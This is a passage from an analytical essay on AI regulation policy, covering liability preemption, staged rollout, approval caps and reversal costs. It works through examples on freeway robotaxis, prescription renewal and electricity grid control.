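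The device law expressly displaces state requirements that differ from the federal ones, while the law on prescription drugs has no such clause. Henry and colleagues' model favors protection where the benefit to others is largest, which is not a reason to protect devices but not drugs. They also describe the policy debate behind the drug case, in which supporters of protection feared that lawsuits would discourage research, and opponents replied that the threat of lawsuits makes companies disclose dangers and withdraw harmful drugs sooner.

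The Court returned to the question in *Monsanto v. Durnell* on June 25, 2026, ruling 7–2 that people could not sue under state law over a pesticide's missing cancer warning, because the Environmental Protection Agency had approved the label without one (Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*). The law firm Dechert notes that the Court relied on *Riegel* and signaled that the same reasoning covers other products governed by laws with similar clauses, including cosmetics and over-the-counter drugs. If Congress writes a federal approval law for AI, one clause could therefore determine whether injured people can sue.

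In *Wyeth*, it mattered that the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA. AI developers often have even more control after approval, as California's robotaxi companies do over their driving software. A permit is therefore a poor reason to shield them from lawsuits over a later version. If a legislature wants approval to protect companies, it could limit the protection to the version the regulator examined, used in the approved conditions, and withhold it from a company that supplied misleading data.

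### When the company knows more than the regulator

A company that knows more than its regulator also has reasons to sound confident. Suppose a system brings a benefit of 10 if it is safe, all of which the company collects, and does harm of 40 if it is unsafe, of which the company pays 10. The company gains on average from continuing if it thinks the chance of safety is above 50%, but society gains on average only if the chance is above 80%. A company that privately believes the chance is 65% will continue and, if asked, may say 95%.

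Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, call this kind of belief "weak optimism". They looked for the policy that best protects the public in the worst case, when the regulator doesn't know what the company might learn or how quickly. That policy combines a fixed fee to take part, no extra charge for further development, and a hard cap.

Leaving development below the cap uncharged keeps the company responsive to bad news. In the model, the company always wants at least as much development as the regulator does, so if bad news persuades the company to stop, the regulator would want to stop too. A charge on each step could make the company stop when both would gain from continuing. The cap limits how far the company can continue after the regulator would want it to stop. In the worst case, disasters are rare, and each month without one makes the company slightly more confident,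 just enough to continue. Without a cap, the public's expected losses can then grow without limit, and a steady tax on development may not prevent this.

The cap can rise only when the regulator's own evidence improves. The physicians who review renewals in Utah's prescription pilot work for Doctronic, so if the state moves to the next phase on their figures alone, it relies partly on the company's optimism. The independent evaluation that Utah has started is more useful for deciding whether to raise the cap, and freeway tests at closures that California's DMV chose itself would be too.

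One drawback of a hard cap is that it also stops a company that is right to be confident. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that nobody can undo development once it has happened, which makes a cap easier to justify. That assumption fits the spread of a dangerous technique better than it fits a robotaxi fleet, which a regulator can shrink.

### When later review is worth its cost

In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study cases where an activity's harm can be discovered only once it is in use and the decision to allow it is costly to reverse. They find that a regulator should block the activity in advance only if its expected effect is negative and the cost of reversal is above a certain level.

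Suppose a system is equally likely to bring a benefit of 10 a year or do harm of 20 a year, over five years. On average it does harm of 5 a year, so it looks like a bad bet. But if the first year reveals which kind it is, and the regulator can stop a harmful one at a cost of *k*, the expected result is

−5 + 0.5 × 40 − 0.5*k* = 15 − 0.5*k*

The regulator should allow the system if *k* is below 30. Taking Waymo's cars off the freeways mainly lengthened riders' trips, so *k* was small. *k* would be much larger for a screening service that had laid off half its radiologists.

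Companies can influence the cost of reversal. Ottaviani and Wickelgren note that after regulators approved its purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook began integrating the two platforms, which made a later breakup more costly. They show that a company free to choose will make reversal more expensive than is good for society. A supplier of medical software could raise the cost of reversal by offering discounts to hospitals that cut staff. A regulator that plans to rely on later review should therefore decide before launch what fallback hospitals must keep.

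The threat of reversal can also deter a company from releasing a useful product if the company would bear the cost of shutting it down and receive too little of the benefit. The regulator could offer compensation or promise to reverse only in bad cases, though outsiders would find it hard to check whether it had kept that promise. But fear of reversal may also lead a company to behave better.

Ottaviani and Wickelgren also warn that approving a product with a condition is much like refusing it if the condition prevents anyone from learning how the product performs. For example, a permit that kept robotaxis off every freeway with scheduled roadworks would protect the workers, but no one would learn whether the cars could handle a closure.

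### A five-year example

A hypothetical example shows how the speed of withdrawal affects the choice between full entry and a small first stage. Suppose present practice kills 1,000 people a year. An AI system has a 70% chance of cutting deaths by 30%, which would save 300 lives a year, and a 30% chance of raising them by 50%, which would cause 500 more deaths a year. One year of use is enough to show whether the system lowers or raises deaths.

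In the first year of full use, the expected saving is

0.7 × 300 − 0.3 × 500 = 60 lives

If the system is good, it stays in full use for four more years, which saves an expected 0.7 × 4 × 300 = 840 more lives. If it is bad and the regulator needs another year to withdraw it, the expected loss from the delay is 0.3 × 500 = 150 lives. Starting at one-tenth scale divides the first-year saving and the loss from the delay by ten, but a good system still expands fully in the second year.

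| Policy | First year | Later years, if good | Slow withdrawal, if bad | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full entry, instant withdrawal | 60 | 840 | 0 | 900 |
| One-tenth first, instant withdrawal | 6 | 840 | 0 | 846 |
| Full entry, withdrawal takes a year | 60 | 840 | −150 | 750 |
| One-tenth first, withdrawal takes a year | 6 | 840 | −15 | 831 |

Full entry is better than the small stage if the regulator can withdraw the system in less than 0.4 years, or nearly five months. If the regulator could never withdraw the system after full entry, the expected saving would be only 300.

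These are averages, and a regulator may also care about the worst outcome. Even with instant withdrawal, full entry risks 500 extra deaths in the first year, while the small stage risks 50. Reasonable people could disagree about whether to give up 54 expected lives to avoid that risk.

However, a year of the small stage may not show whether a system is good or bad. At one-tenth scale, a good system would be associated with about 70 deaths and a bad one with about 150, a gap that chance would rarely hide. At one-hundredth scale, the numbers would be about 7 and 15. If the regulator treated 10 deaths or fewer as a sign of a good system, it would mistake a bad system for a good one a little over 10% of the time, and a good one for a bad one slightly less often. A company may also choose the easiest places for its first stage, and some faults, such as a shortage of remote assistants, appear only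 in a large fleet.

Each extra year at one-tenth scale means 204 fewer expected lives saved, because the system saves 6 on average instead of the 210 it would save if the good version were in full use. If the small stage took two years to produce a result and withdrawal took another, the total would fall from 831 to 627, below the 750 from full entry. A small stage is therefore worth having only if it is designed to produce a result.

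### From conditions to instruments

The models suggest some of the conditions in the table below, and the others come from the earlier evidence on oversight and Shavell's work on liability. No single row is enough to decide which instrument to use.

| Condition | If it holds | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator can reverse the deployment quickly | Earlier and wider entry, with a ready power to withdraw | Small stages under a hard cap, with a fallback in place |
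| The worst single accident is small | Trials in ordinary use | Tests that cannot cause the accident; a moratorium on the dangerous function until they succeed |
| Use reveals harm quickly | Short stages | Controlled trials and long follow-up |
| Victims can trace harm to its cause | Liability | Approval, with compulsory logs and audits |
| The company can pay for the harm | Liability without compulsory cover | Compulsory insurance, or a limit on scale |
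| Overseers have the skill, time and information to catch errors | Human approval or monitoring | A narrower operating domain, or automatic limits |
| Much of the benefit goes to others | Subsidies, or easier approval with less liability | Full liability |

Robotaxis on freeways, prescription renewal and control of an electricity grid give very different answers:

| Condition | Freeway robotaxis | Prescription renewal | Grid control |
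|---|---|---|---|
| Quick reversal | Yes | Yes, while doctors have the time to take patients back | Operators can disconnect the AI, but not undo a blackout |
| Small worst accident | Fairly, though it could kill several people | Usually one patient, but a bad update could harm many | No |
| Fast learning | For closures, with deliberate tests; not for deaths | For wrong renewals; slowly for side effects | No, for large blackouts |
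| Traceable cause | Usually, from logs and video | Often not | Partly, since many parties act at once |
| Ability to pay | Yes for Waymo; perhaps not for a small rival | Uncertain | No, for a large blackout |
| Competent overseers | Not in time to stop a fast car | Yes, if they see the patient's records | For advice, but not for events that take seconds |
| Benefit to others | Possibly large, but unproven on freeways | Large for patients who struggle to see a doctor | Large if it prevents outages |

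### Freeway robotaxis

The first two rows support letting robotaxis onto freeways under a regulator that can remove them, and California removed them within a week of the November incidents. But the DMV could add a step in which only part of a fleet uses freeways, since it already has the power to limit a fleet's size.

Waymo would also learn more slowly from a smaller fleet. Its cars had roughly two incursions a month before the May pause, so a tenth of the fleet would have had one about every five months. This stage would therefore need the deliberate tests at closures suggested earlier. Waymo usually runs closed-course trials and phased tests on public roads when it expands, according to Paoletto, so tests at closures would not be a new kind of burden.

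Liability suits this case well, because the cars record what happened and Waymo can pay. A smaller company would need more coverage than the $5 million California requires. The possible benefit to other drivers is still too uncertain to justify protecting companies from claims.

### Prescription renewal

Utah's pilot counts patients, although the risk is far greater with flecainide than with vitamin E. The state could instead count renewals separately for each dangerous drug and require a physician's approval until the program had handled enough of them. By the 3/*n* rule, 300 flecainide renewals without an error would show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%. A vitamin would need fewer renewals because the risk is lower.

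Liability is weaker for prescription renewals than on the roads, because the family and the court may be unable to tell whether a renewed drug or the patient's disease caused a death. Regulators therefore have to rely more on approval and monitoring, and reviewers need access to the patient's medical record. Compulsory insurance would still help in cases that victims can prove. The benefit to patients who can't easily see a doctor doesn't justify skipping the evaluation, though it might justify a state subsidy for it.

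### Control of an electricity grid

A mistake on a power grid can affect a much larger area than a car crash. In August 2003, a failure that began in Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Operators at the utility FirstEnergy had not noticed that their alarm software had stopped working. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell estimated that the blackout caused about 90 deaths in New York City alone.

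Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI controller would prevent $50 million a year in losses from ordinary outages but might cause a $10 billion blackout. The controller is worth using if the yearly chance of that blackout is below 1 in 200. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this from experience would take 600 years without such a blackout on one grid, or 30 years on 20 similar grids. No company could insure itself for the full loss, and an operator can't correct a failure that spreads in seconds.

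A moratorium suits AI that operates switches on the main electricity transmission network without human approval, but not more limited uses. The AI could still forecast demand and suggest actions when operators have minutes to check them. It could also run alongside operators, generating commands that are not carried out, so that engineers could compare them with what the operators did. Real control could begin on a small section that the utility can isolate, with separate, simpler equipment that blocks any command outside safe limits. The condition for lifting the moratorium would then be based on the controller's performance in simulated emergencies and how reliably the equipment enforces those limits, because measuring a blackout rate would take centuries.

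### Where instruments help or hinder one another

In Henry and colleagues' model, approval and liability together achieve the best result when a product has moderate benefits for others, but neither does so alone. Approval controls launch, and liability discourages the firm from persisting with poor products. Regulators can also make approval conditional on keeping the logs that a court will need later.

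Staged rollout makes insurance easier. A start-up with $50 million may be able to pay for the harm its product would do in one city, but not nationwide. Each stage also gives insurers claims data they can use to price the next. Staging doesn't help with a single huge accident, such as a blackout, which a small deployment may cause as easily as a large one.

Human oversight can interfere with staged rollout, because mistakes that reviewers correct may never appear in the AI's record. A regulator that plans to remove the reviewers later therefore needs a count of their corrections, just as it would need a count of safety drivers' interventions before removing them from self-driving trucks.

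Penalties can discourage a company from looking for danger. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus) models a firm that can put resources into either making its product succeed or investigating its possible harms before launch. The regulator can act only after launch. If it allows products whose harm is unknown, a firm that finds and reveals a harm is fined. If it bans such products but takes all the profit in fines once the harm is known, the firm gains nothing by revealing the harm. In both cases the firm doesn't investigate, even though the regulator makes the right decision about each product.

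The model concerns products that are hard to change, so it is too pessimistic about software, which a firm can often repair once it knows the fault. But the conflict is real wherever a company that reports a problem first must also pay for it first. A US aviation program run by NASA offers a partial remedy. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to it can usually avoid a penalty from the Federal Aviation Administration. A regulator of AI could reduce fines for faults that a company reports early and keep the heaviest fines for faults it hides. Victims should still be able to claim damages, since their losses are the same either way.
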